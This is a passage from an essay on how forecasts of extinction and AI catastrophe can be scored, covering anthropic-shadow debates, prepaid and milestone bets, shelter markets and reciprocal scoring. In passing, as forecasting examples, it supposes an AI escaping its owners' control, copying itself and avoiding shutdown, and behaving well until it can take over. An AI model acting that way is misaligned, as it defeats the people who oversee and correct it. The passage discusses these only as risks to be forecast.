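| 10 | 26% | 48% |
| 30 | 4% | 43% |
| 80 | 0.02% | 33% |

Nuclear weapons have existed for about eighty years, long enough to rule out a constant 10% yearly chance that they will cause human extinction. But someone who puts the chance at 1% a year has lost only about half of her credibility relative to Oscar, and a 1% yearly chance still means a 63% chance of extinction within a century.

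A prophet who is certain of the day, as Camping was, gives survival no chance, so one uneventful day refutes him. By contrast, a pessimist might think there is no danger until somebody builds a certain kind of machine, and a 10% yearly risk after that. If nobody has built it, ten years of survival are no evidence against her view. If somebody built it two years ago, only those two years count, and a listener who initially gave her a 50% chance of being right should still give her about 45%. Many warnings about AI have this form. Unless the pessimist has described the dangerous machine in advance, she can say every year that it hasn't arrived.

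The same arithmetic shows how much credibility an optimist gains by winning a prepaid bet. Colbourn gave the world about a 50% chance of lasting until his debt to Grilo is due, and Grilo was practically certain that it would. If Grilo wins, someone who trusted them equally should favor him by 2 to 1. Even a completely confident optimist couldn't gain more than that against a 50% forecast. Against a pessimist who put the chance of doom at 35%, the ratio would be about 1.5 to 1.

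If the world lasts until the start of 2030, optimists will have won all three main bets, but because of a single outcome. Suppose Colbourn gave the world a 50% chance of reaching 2030. Losing to both Grilo and Caplan would then count against his forecast by a factor of two in total, since a world that reaches 2030 has already passed 2027.

### If nobody could have seen the alternative

So far, the calculation has treated survival like any other observation. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* objects that if the world had ended, nobody would be here to check the prophecies, so for all we know, doomsday preachers are very good at predicting the end of the world. This would be an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because only survivors can collect the evidence.

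The philosopher John Leslie told a story that makes this objection hard to accept. A firing squad of fifty expert marksmen all fire at a prisoner, and he survives. Although he couldn't wonder about his survival if they hadn't all missed, he should still suspect that they missed on purpose, because fifty accidental misses are far less likely than a plot.

Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, describes a version that involves a choice. You pick one of two guns at random, knowing that one fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger at your own head, survive, and must then either keep that gun for a second round or switch to the other. A player who always keeps the gun has about a 50% chance of living through both rounds. A player who always switches has about one chance in a thousand, because he is certain to use the dangerous gun once. An outside bettor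 would therefore back the player who keeps the gun. If survival were no evidence about which gun you held, you should instead be indifferent between keeping it and switching.

### The anthropic shadow

The best-known argument on the other side is about volcanoes. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, consider an eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago. Let *P* be the probability of such an eruption in a given period, and *Q* the probability that humanity survives one. People exist afterwards if there is no eruption, which has probability 1 − *P*, or if there is one and they survive it, which has probability *PQ*. Given that people exist, the probability that there was an eruption is

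*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

"Anthropic Shadow: Observation Selection Effects and Human Extinction Risks" gives an example in which the probability of an eruption, *P*, is 50% and the probability that people survive it, *Q*, is 10%. Out of 1,000 possible histories, 500 have no eruption, 50 have one that people survive, and 450 end in extinction. Only 50 of the 550 histories with people left in them, or one in eleven, contain an eruption, so the true probability is 5.5 times what survivors would estimate from their past. In general, the ratio is (1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*, which grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. The paper calls the range of catastrophes that nobody could find in their own past the "anthropic shadow". It concludes that we should have no confidence in estimates from history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

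The dispute affects how we judge the safety of particle accelerators. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees, the astronomer who later bet against Pinker, argued that accelerators are safe because cosmic rays have been causing more violent collisions on the Earth and Moon for 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this should not reassure us, because if a collision had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to observe it.

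Their arithmetic is correct, but they start from a known *P* and calculate what survivors will find. Survivors already know what they found and want to estimate *P*. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the selection effect then cancels out. We can see how by comparing 1,000 possible histories in which *P* is 50% with 1,000 in which it is 10%, keeping *Q* at 10%.

| Outcome | Histories if *P* is 50% | Histories if *P* is 10% |
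|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 900 |
| Eruption, people survive | 50 | 10 |
| Eruption, nobody survives | 450 | 90 |

How deadly eruptions are makes no difference to what Paula should conclude from the record. Suppose she finds the two values for the risk equally plausible and then learns that there has been no eruption. That happens in 500 histories with the higher risk and 900 with the lower, so she should give the higher risk a 36% chance. Those counts would be the same if eruptions were harmless. If she instead finds traces of an eruption, the counts are 50 and 10, and she should give the higher risk an 83% chance. Harmless eruptions would make the counts 500 and 100, which also gives 83%.

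The shadow seems to matter only if Paula takes her own survival for granted. Among histories with survivors, 91% have no eruption if *P* is 50% and 99% if it is 10%, so a clean record would be very weak evidence about the risk. But 910 histories have survivors when the risk is low and only 550 when it is high, so her survival already favors the lower risk. Together, the two pieces of evidence bring her back to a 36% probability that the risk is high. Thomas describes taking survival for granted as a form of base-rate neglect.

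Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's geology and would have existed whatever happened here. She could have discovered that an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so she can count the fact that none did as evidence about how often volcanoes erupt. An Earthling with the same records knows everything relevant that she knows, and Thomas sees no reason why the Earthling's estimate should be different.

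A catastrophe that nobody survives has a past frequency of zero in every record, and zero is probably too low an estimate of its chance. Similarly, a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row probably has some chance of landing heads, but the 1,000 tails are excellent evidence that this chance is small.

### What each side has to assume

Anyone who defends the anthropic shadow has to explain why we may ignore the evidence from our own survival. Crisford could justify this only by assuming that there are a very large number of inhabited planets, and that you should think of yourself as a random member of the observers who live at the same point in their planet's history as you do in ours. Under these assumptions, a few planets will always get this far, however dangerous planets are, and you were bound to be on one of them, so your existence is no evidence about the danger.

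The result depends mostly on the choice of group. If the group includes everyone who has ever lived on any of the planets, the anthropic shadow disappears and only the Doomsday Argument remains. That argument holds that the future is probably short, because otherwise we would be unusually early in history. Crisford points out that Bostrom rejected the Doomsday Argument because its conclusion depends so heavily on the choice of group.

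The two leading rules for reasoning about one's own existence don't produce the anthropic shadow by themselves. The first treats you as a random member of the observers who actually exist, and the second also gives extra weight to possible worlds with more observers. Rose (2024) recommended Thomas's paper to the Effective Altruism Forum in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, and a commenter named Trammell then tested both rules on a single planet that lasts at most two years, with a yearly risk of either 50% or 10%. Under either rule, anyone alive in the second year should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 36%. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found that the first rule gives 38.5% if there are two planets. Trammell traced this difference to the Doomsday Argument. The difference is much too small to support the claim that survival is no evidence.

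Thomas's reply to the Doomsday Argument also assumes that when a person knows the chance of an event, her confidence in it should normally equal that chance, even if the event affects how many people will exist. *Doomsday and objective chance* (Thomas 2021) defends a version of this principle. Other philosophers prefer to start with someone who doesn't yet know which person in the world she is. When she finds out, she has reason to favor worlds with fewer people, so her confidence can't match the known chances both before and after. Thomas maintains the principle for ordinary people, who know who they are, and is not much concerned with whether it holds for someone who doesn't.

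His assumption seems much easier to accept, since people make it whenever they estimate a coin's bias without asking how the tosses might affect the world's population. If he is right, ten years of survival should reduce belief in Nora's hazard rate to 26%, even though nobody would have been alive to record the alternative. Someone who believes in the anthropic shadow would leave it at 50%. If humanity had a 1% chance of surviving the Cold War under one theory and a 90% chance under another, our survival favors the second by 90 to 1. The post *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* describes people who use the shadow to dismiss that survival as evidence.

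### The age of the Earth and of the species

Some researchers have looked for evidence that would remain valid even if the shadow were real. The physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom used the date when the Earth formed to study events such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody could see it coming, so the fact that we still see stars is not evidence against it.

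But if such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Suppose they strike any given region once every billion years on average. A planet that formed four billion years before the Earth would have had to escape them for four billion fewer years, making it about 55 times as likely to survive long enough to produce observers. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) combine this with a model of when habitable planets form. They rule out an average interval of less than 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, and less than 1.1 billion with 99.9%.

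The result depends on the model of planet formation and on a constant rate of catastrophe, though Tegmark and Bostrom expect better figures to change the bounds only modestly. Thomas objects that they discarded good evidence. Simply counting the time the universe has lasted without vacuum decay reaching us would have given a bound of 4.5 billion years by the same 95% standard. A more serious limitation is that the method covers only permanent destruction from causes unrelated to human technology. It does reassure us about accelerators, because nature produces similar collisions at least a thousand times as often, but it doesn't apply to nuclear war or engineered diseases.

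The survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years limits how high the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes combined could be, including causes nobody has thought of. If that risk were 1 in 14,000, surviving this long would be about a million times less likely than if the risk were negligible. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, therefore treat 1 in 14,000 as an almost certain upper limit. They think the true figure is likely below 1 in 87,000, or below 1 in 870,000 if they count the two million years of the genus *Homo*.

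They took the worry about selection seriously and tested it. Perhaps a species needs a long time to develop science, in which case only species with long histories can ever measure them. But if extinction were common, the few species lucky enough to develop science would mostly be the ones that did so quickly, and they would find short histories behind them. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modeled science as the result of one chance development, their limits changed by less than a factor of two, however rare they made it. The limits failed only if science almost had to take close to 200,000 years. That seems implausible, since some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools by 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe. (On Thomas's view, the limits needed no correction in the first place.)

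The bound is convincing, but it applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over human history, so a pessimist about a new technology can accept it. It is more useful against someone who claims that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping us out each year. That person has to explain how modern conditions have made such diseases at least 14 times as dangerous as they were for our ancestors.

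### Counting near misses

Nobody survives to observe an extinction, but people do survive near misses, so near misses seem to offer evidence about newer dangers too. If asteroids or volcanoes often killed everyone on a planet, they should also quite often come close to doing so. One reader of *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* thought the anthropic shadow was a weak argument in the case of these dangers because scientists know of few near misses or none. This reasoning works only for catastrophes that can also happen in milder forms, which excludes vacuum decay, for example.

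A count of near misses adds almost nothing to an estimate of risk unless we also know how close each one came to catastrophe. Suppose historians find 20 occasions in eighty years when nuclear war nearly broke out, and none when it did. By Laplace's rule, the next occasion has a 1 in 22 chance of leading to war. Since they come once every four years, the risk is about 1.1% a year. Now suppose new archives raise the count to 200. The chance that the next occasion leads to war falls to 1 in 202, but they come two and a half times a year, so the annual risk is about 1.2%. Ignoring near misses and applying the rule to eighty years without nuclear war gives 1 in 82, which is also about 1.2%.

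Estimates of the risk of human-made catastrophe usually depend on someone's judgment. John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even." Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction. With Kennedy's lower figure, the risk of extinction that year would have been about 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk from all natural causes. Kennedy knew more about the crisis than almost anyone, but nobody can check his estimate, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' figure is only an illustration.

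Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a near miss happened. Ćirković and colleagues call the Toba eruption perhaps the one existential catastrophe that almost happened, because it may have reduced humanity to around 1,000 people. Nine years later, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cited climate records that show no severe volcanic winter in East Africa at the time, and archaeological finds suggesting that people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption.

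## Scoring predictions on events that come before the catastrophe

Nobody will be left to score a correct forecast of extinction, so the usual scoring rules reward reporting a probability of zero. Suppose Quentin thinks there is a probability *p* that humanity will die out by 2050, and he reports a probability *f*. His expected Brier score is (1 − *p*)*f*² and his expected logarithmic score is (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*), and both are best when *f* is zero, whatever *p* is.

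Forecasting sites still ask about the catastrophe itself. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) includes a question on whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Metaculus gives points instead of money, and on questions like this one it encourages people to report what they really believe but has to rely on their honesty.

*Probability of AI-caused disaster* points out that someone who bets Yes on extinction in a prediction market can never collect any winnings. A list of Manifold markets beside *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* once showed a 7% chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. Another market on the same question stood at 12%, but Manifold would cancel that one in 2027 and return everybody's stakes. In the ordinary market, a Yes buyer loses her stake if humanity survives. With the early cancellation she gets it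 back, so she can push the price up at almost no cost, and nobody profits by pushing it down again.

Neither price measures traders' beliefs well. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post, compares such markets to opinion polls and notes that people who bet on No can usually earn more elsewhere. Of the two markets, the cancelled one is more like a poll.

### Paying the forecaster first

A prepaid bet solves the problem of the missing payout by moving money to the start, and a scoring rule can do the same. For example, an organizer could pay Quentin 2*f* − *f*² dollars when he reports a probability *f* of catastrophe, then collect 2*f* − 1 dollars from him at the deadline if people are still alive. If *f* is below 50%, 2*f* − 1 is negative, so the organizer would instead pay him 1 − 2*f* dollars at the deadline.

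| Report | Quentin gets at once | Later, if people survive | Total if they survive | Total if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.00 | He gets $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.00 |
| 10% | $0.19 | He gets $0.80 | $0.99 | $0.19 |
| 50% | $0.75 | Nothing | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| 90% | $0.99 | He pays $0.80 | $0.19 | $0.99 |

In both outcomes, his total is one dollar minus the Brier score he would have received if somebody could always record the result. His expected total is

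2*f* − *f*² − (1 − *p*)(2*f* − 1) = 1 − *p* + *p*² − (*f* − *p*)².

His report *f* appears only in the last term on the right, which is zero when he reports *p* and negative otherwise. He therefore does best by telling the truth.

This proof assumes that the forecaster values a dollar now and a dollar later equally. If a later dollar is worth only *d* dollars to him today, his best report is 1 − *d*(1 − *p*). At 5% interest over ten years, *d* is 0.61, so a forecaster who is certain that humanity will survive does best to report a 39% chance of catastrophe.

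The organizer could add interest to the later payment, which works if Quentin spends each payment as it arrives. But if he can also save and borrow at 5%, he can turn the later payment into cash today, and his bank, like the organizer, can settle his account only if people survive. He then has 1 − *f*² dollars today whatever happens, so he should report zero again. A forecaster who reports 90% may also fail to repay the 80 cents. The formula probably works best with small sums and people who don't think about their bank accounts when they answer.

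### Betting on milestones

Most people who want to test a pessimist's forecast look for a precursor, an observable event that should come before the catastrophe, or make it more likely, and that leaves people alive to check it. In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong claimed there was a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett, who later bet Caplan about his exams, disagreed, as did another AI researcher, Tamay Besiroglu.

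Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven events and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of them would happen. They offered even odds on a deadline at the start of 2026. For the start of 2030, their opponent had to risk three dollars for every dollar Barnett and Besiroglu risked. The table lists the seven events, along with what happened or what Barnett later thought of the condition.

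| Event | Outcome or Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | The existing trend pointed to 90% within a few years |
| A single training run uses more than 10³⁰ operations, or hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices | The existing trend was enough to get there |
| AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | Happened in 2024, on a sample of the problems |
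| AI solves more than 80% of the hardest APPS coding problems at the first attempt | A program could pass the tests without being correct |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Happened in July 2025 |
| A robot reliably washes, unloads and stacks dishes at close to human speed | He still thought they had been right |
| Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive farther than that in a lifetime |

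Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 at even money on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger risked $1,500 to win $500 on the 2030 one. Barnett conceded both bets in March 2023, and Besiroglu did so in December. Both would have lost on the 2026 terms anyway because of the MATH and Olympiad results, if a 500-problem sample of MATH counts.

Barnett explained that he had misjudged the bet because he relied on descriptions of MATH as very difficult and on the best score so far, which was 6.9%. When a new model did far better that summer, he downloaded the problems and found that many only required plugging numbers into a formula. The 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, a small and already outdated model. He lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. Later he went through the other conditions and found that he had reasoned poorly about almost every one.

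Because the bet was on precursors, Barnett found his mistakes within months and conceded almost three years before the deadline, when there was still time to act on the lesson. One reader thought the lesson was that he should now accept the claim he had bet against, that AI would be extremely dangerous by 2029 at the latest, but Barnett refused. He had moved his median date for AI doing very well on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and his date for AI radically transforming human life from about 2070 to 2047. He expected war, regulation and other delays to cause the gap between the two.

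The odds had also caused confusion. A person who accepted the even-money bet needed to think there was at least a 50% chance of two events by 2026, and the 2030 bet required at least a 75% chance. Critics pointed out that someone who gave the danger a 30% chance, as the original post did, could reasonably agree or disagree with either figure. Barnett expected to lose the 2030 bet, but he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

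Suppose the short-timelines view implies a 90% chance of at least two events by 2026 and the long-timelines view implies 50%. A reader who found the views equally plausible should move to 64% for short timelines after seeing that happen. But Barnett concluded that the bet had been bad even for people who expected AI to take decades. If the long-timelines view implied 80% instead of 50%, the reader should move only to 53%. In that case, the outcome is better evidence of how carefully Barnett had checked the tests than of when AI will become dangerous.

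The conditions could also have misled in the other direction. A reader objected that an AI might become dictator of every country without being able to wash dishes. The original post described a hypothetical AI extremely good at writing software but not much better than existing systems at understanding the physical world. If the danger comes from skill at software, it could arrive while the robot and the car were still failing.

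### Asking forecasters which events would change their minds

Barnett and Besiroglu chose their seven events themselves. A more systematic approach is to ask worried and unworried people which early events would change their estimates, and by how much. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute did this for AI.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability. They usually named events for several successive dates. Staff turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions. One question is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will deprive people of basic rights on a large scale, for example by freezing assets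 belonging to at least 1% of the population for more than a year.

Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the events were and how much each would change their forecasts. A question is informative if its answer could change the forecast a lot and isn't already nearly certain, so a question about a spectacular event with a one in a million chance scores badly. On average, the questions due by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular questions about AI on Metaculus and Manifold. The best question in the set asked about AI causing deaths on a large scale and governments failing to respond effectively. Knowing its answer would remove only about 6% of a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.3% for the best of the popular questions.

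The experts cared more about whether researchers had learned to control advanced AI, while the superforecasters looked for evidence of actual harm. All the experts in the survey were worried and all the superforecasters were skeptical, so nobody can tell whether they preferred different questions because of their training or their opinions. The survey also had few forecasters, and the judgments were hard to make because most of the superforecasters put the chance of extinction well below 1%.

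To see how much such an event should change people's views, suppose Sam is worried about an AI catastrophe and Tess isn't. They consider whether an AI will escape its owners' control by 2030 and cost at least five million dollars to stop.

| | Sam | Tess |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction by 2100 | 20% | 1% |
| Chance that the AI escapes by 2030 | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of extinction if it does | 26% | 4% |
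| Chance of extinction if it doesn't | 16% | 0.67% |

If an AI escapes, Tess should quadruple her estimate and Sam should raise his by less than a third, but the gap between them still grows from 19 percentage points to 22. If none escapes, the gap shrinks to about 15. On average, Sam expects Tess to end up at 2% (0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 0.67%), and she expects him to end up at 17%. Each therefore expects the other's estimate to move closer to their own. They don't expect their own estimates to change on average, because if they did, they should have changed them already.

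Learning whether an AI had escaped would also do little to improve Sam's or Tess's forecast of extinction. By his own estimate, Sam's expected Brier score would improve by 1.5%, from 0.16 to 0.1576. Tess's would improve by about 1%.

The institute found much the same with real people. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical, and had them argue for eight weeks. The median worried participant went from a 25% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 to 20%, and the median skeptic from 0.10% to 0.12%. The best question they found for narrowing the disagreement was whether evaluators would conclude before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to reduce a gap of 22.7 points to 21.5. (Rosenberg (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, gives the journal version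 of the study.)

The two groups' forecasts were closer for the distant future. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects, such as a huge fall in population or well-being, within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what will happen between 2030 and 2100, a period that questions settled by 2030 can't cover.

Another limit of scoring a tree like this is that, although somebody can score Sam's 40% and Tess's 10% in 2030, nobody can ever score his 26% or her 4%, because those are still forecasts of extinction. Metaculus has questions on both probabilities, and forecasters answering them have the same incentive to say zero.

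### Tickets to a shelter

In *Refuge Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed selling places in a shelter, which traders would value more as a disaster approached and could still use afterwards. He imagined a mine stocked with years of food and power, where survival experts would live alongside thirty amateurs. Tickets for the amateurs' places would be on sale years ahead, for particular dates. If people came to expect a disaster on those dates, the ticket price would rise, and anyone watching it would have a warning before the disaster happened.

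The price would also depend on interest rates and on how rich people were. In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson therefore proposed building an equally spartan hotel beside each shelter. The same economic influences would affect both, but only the shelter would protect its guests. The number of hotel tickets people would give for one shelter ticket would then indicate the danger. He estimated that a two-million-dollar shelter could support 36 people for four years, which works out to less than 14,000 dollars per person per year.

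Suppose a week in the hotel costs 100 dollars and a week in the shelter costs 150. If buyers would pay 50,000 dollars for a place in the shelter once disaster struck, the extra 50 dollars implies a 0.1% chance of disaster that week. If they would pay five million, it implies a 0.001% chance. Nobody knows which figure is right, so the price difference at any one time is weak evidence of the risk. A sudden doubling of the difference would be much stronger evidence that the risk had risen, provided that the amount buyers would pay in a disaster hadn't doubled instead.

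Hanson also wanted tickets that were valid only under certain conditions. For example, some would be valid only if governments began to cool the climate artificially, and others only if governments didn't. Comparing their prices would show which policy traders thought was safer.

A reader objected that people in power would confiscate the tickets as soon as war looked likely. Hanson answered that ticket prices would still be useful if there were a substantial chance that the shelter would honor the tickets. Doubts about this would distort the comparison between two policies only if traders expected one policy to make confiscation more likely. The comparison seems safe from this distortion for many policies, though probably not for ones that would put soldiers in charge of the shelters. A more basic problem is that ticket prices can reflect only the risk of disasters the shelter protects against.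 If people thought a hostile AI would dig them out of the shelter, they would pay nothing extra for a ticket, even if they were sure the AI was coming.

*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* also objects that the market penalizes traders who overestimate the risk much more reliably than those who underestimate it. Suppose the true chance of disaster is 1% a year. Victor thinks it is 5%, overpays for tickets every year, and gradually runs out of money. Uma thinks it is zero and sells tickets too cheaply, but she has a 61% chance of making money every year for fifty years. Even when disaster comes, she suffers for her mistake only if the shelter honors the tickets and people outside do worse than people inside. The post suggests markets in near misses instead, such as meteors that pass closer than the Moon, or accidents with dangerous germs. These happen often enough to cost Uma money too, but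 traders would still have to agree on how near each miss was.

### Betting on protective laws

Under a 2026 proposal, pessimists would bet on the adoption of policies that might prevent the catastrophe, such as a moratorium on building data centers or a US-China agreement on advanced AI. A pessimist is more likely to live to enjoy her winnings if the policy is adopted, and otherwise she loses money she expects to have little use for.

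*Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* works out the effect on prices. If extinction cancels a bet, only the futures in which people survive matter to the bettor. Her break-even price for a ticket that pays one dollar is therefore the probability of the event *given* survival. Suppose Wendy thinks a moratorium has a 10% chance of passing. She gives herself a 90% chance of being alive to use the money if it passes and 50% if it doesn't. Her break-even price is

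(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.167,

or about 17 cents. Someone who agrees about the 10%, but sees no danger, should happily sell her a ticket at 13 cents. They would be trading purely because they disagree about extinction, which is just what a bet on extinction was supposed to achieve.

An onlooker sees only that a woman paid 13 cents. She might fear extinction, or she might see no danger and think the moratorium has a 15% chance. He would have to know her forecast of American politics to learn anything about her fears.

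The effect is also tiny for the short markets that most people trade. The post's example is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which would disrupt the supply of advanced chips and delay AI. If the chance of doom by the end of the year is 3%, but only 0.2% if there is an invasion, a 9-cent ticket should be worth about 9.3 cents. The effect could be larger in a longer market, but only disasters that come before the bettor would have missed the money contribute to it. If the moratorium question is settled in 2029 and the world ends in 2033, Wendy still has four years to miss the money she lost.

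It is also unclear which side a pessimist should take. Politicians may pass a safety law because they are cautious and have been reducing the danger all along, or because something has frightened them. Commenters on the 2026 proposal added that money might matter less after an excellent policy, either because the danger had passed or because machines had made everyone rich. One noted that Wendy's ticket would give opponents of the moratorium a reason to block it. A pessimist with 100 dollars to spare who wants a moratorium should probably give the money to people campaigning for one.

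### Markets on smaller disasters

The superforecasters in the institute's study thought they would learn most from actual harm, and traders can bet on that directly. Scrooge McDuck proposes markets on AI disasters of various sizes. The worst plagues, wars and financial crises are rare but far larger than medium-sized ones, and their sizes roughly follow a curve called a power law. If AI disasters follow one too, traders could price the small ones and extend the curve to the largest.

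Suppose markets give a 10% chance of an AI disaster that kills at least 100 people, and a 3% chance of one that kills at least 1,000. If the probability falls by the same ratio with each further tenfold increase in deaths, the chance of a disaster that kills all eight billion of us is about 1 in 136,000. If the second market is at 5% instead, the same calculation gives about 1 in 2,400. Ordinary noise in one price can therefore change the estimate more than fiftyfold.

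The curve may also not continue that far. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* cites a Metaculus forecast that if AI causes an extreme disaster, there is a 50% chance it will wipe out most of humanity. Forecasters disagreed widely, with lower and upper quantiles of 15% and 87.5%. People who give such numbers are imagining an AI that defeats humanity, not an unusually large industrial accident, and a count of accidents may be of little use in estimating how likely that is.

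Many people find markets like these repugnant. During the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, which directly killed 31 people, traders on Polymarket bet more than $1.2 million on questions like how far the fires would spread and when firefighters would contain them. Pietruska reports in *Catastrophe markets* that critics accused the site of turning disaster into a game. One commenter on the site warned that somebody who bet against containment would have a reason to commit arson. Another replied that an average person couldn't influence most of these markets.

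The reply is weak for a wildfire, because one person with a match can start one. For AI, the people best placed to profit would be those working on it. An engineer who noticed a dangerous fault could buy tickets on an accident and keep quiet. Insurers have long dealt with a similar problem by requiring customers to show that they stand to lose from the event. According to Pietruska, early rain insurance in the 1920s had no such requirement, so people insured other people's businesses and hoped for bad weather.

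Catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes, create better incentives. Investors lose their money if the disaster happens, and the insurer uses it to help pay claims. Nobody outside the disaster zone profits from the damage, but the bonds' price still reflects how likely investors think the disaster is. Investors also want to be paid for taking the risk (they earned 20% in 2023), so the price tends to overstate the danger.

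A different objection is that such bets are wrong even if they cause no harm. In early 2026 the prediction market Kalshi let people bet on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon by a certain date, then withdrew the market after an outcry. Boyd (2026), in *What's Wrong with Betting on Death and Destruction?*, considers the complaint that bettors are hoping for people to die, but notes that this can't explain why betting *against* a nuclear launch also seems distasteful. Drawing on Kant's ethics, he suggests instead that the bettor treats other people's lives as a means of making money. Since that would also condemn a bet on a basketball game, Boyd concludes that the wrong lies in the callousness of treating people this way when they may suffer and die.

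His objection is persuasive when people gamble for fun on a fire that is still burning. It is less persuasive when a researcher bets on AI accidents because she wants someone to prevent them, although the people who bet against her may well be gambling for fun. Sites that award only points avoid most of both problems, but they give people less reason to answer carefully.

### Agreeing on what the event would mean

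A question about an earlier event tests a forecast of catastrophe only to the extent that both sides agree on how the event is connected to the catastrophe, even if the question is well worded, the judge is honest and the stakes are inoffensive. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* notes that people who disagree often have different models of the world, so a shared list of conditional questions can miss the source of their disagreement.

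Suppose one forecaster expects AI to cause a series of worsening accidents before it causes a catastrophe, and another expects a dangerous AI to behave perfectly until it is strong enough to take over. They might both give a 30% chance of a serious accident by 2030, so they have no reason to bet against each other on it. If no accident happens, the first forecaster should become less worried about a catastrophe. The second can fairly say that she shouldn't, because her view never implied that there would be accidents, but she would say the same thing if she were making excuses.

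Forecasters can at least write down beforehand how much each result would change their views, as Christiano did with the Olympiad gold medal. Readers could then hold him to that change, though they still had to judge whether a medal justified it.

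## Scoring predictions against other people's forecasts

An organizer can immediately compare Sam's forecast of a 20% chance of extinction, and Tess's of 1%, with other people's forecasts, whereas the outcome would be known too late to reward either of them. Researchers have designed several ways to pay forecasters based on such comparisons. Forecasters get the money while they are alive to spend it, so they no longer do best by reporting zero whatever they believe. Whether they do best by reporting what they believe depends on what they expect other people to report.

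### Guessing the other group's median

In reciprocal scoring, an organizer rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. As *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes it, the organizer recruits people with good forecasting records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and gives everyone the same question. People can share research and argue within their own group. Each person then predicts the other group's median forecast, and closer predictions earn larger prizes.

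In *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Alexander explains the hope behind this scoring method. If all the teams expect one another to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer becomes a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it.

Suppose a forecaster's own estimate is *m* and she expects the other group to say *g*. She cares about being close to the truth, with weight *α*, and about the prize, with weight *π*. If she dislikes misses in proportion to their square, her best report is

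*f* = (*αm* + *πg*) / (*α* + *π*).

When *g* equals *m*, she reports what she believes. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, this happens because everybody's research is imperfect but right on average, so her own estimate is also her best guess of theirs. A forecaster who thinks a disaster has a 10% chance but expects the others to say 1% should report 5.5% if she weights the truth and the prize equally, and 1% if she cares only about the prize.

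People can settle on a useless answer even if they expect no bias in one another. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and they win only if all three agree. Any of these answers will win if everyone expects the others to give it, and zero takes the least effort. Suppose, however, that Bob and Charlie know that one member of the group always does the work, and everyone believes that all who do it will reach the same number. Bob and Charlie have to do the work too, because 500 million is the only answer that can win.

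The designers also suggest choosing people whose past forecasts were well calibrated, to stop forecasters from copying a bias they expect in the other group. They recommend large groups because a forecaster may ignore an obscure article if she doubts that the others have seen it. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. Requiring everyone to contribute to the discussion discourages laziness, and anonymity makes it harder for friends in opposite groups to agree on an answer.

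The calculation about the article is less reassuring than it looks, because whoever finds the article must also persuade enough colleagues to move the median. That may be easy with a new statistic, but it is much harder with an argument that AI will kill everyone, which all 50 may have already read without being convinced.

### Two experiments

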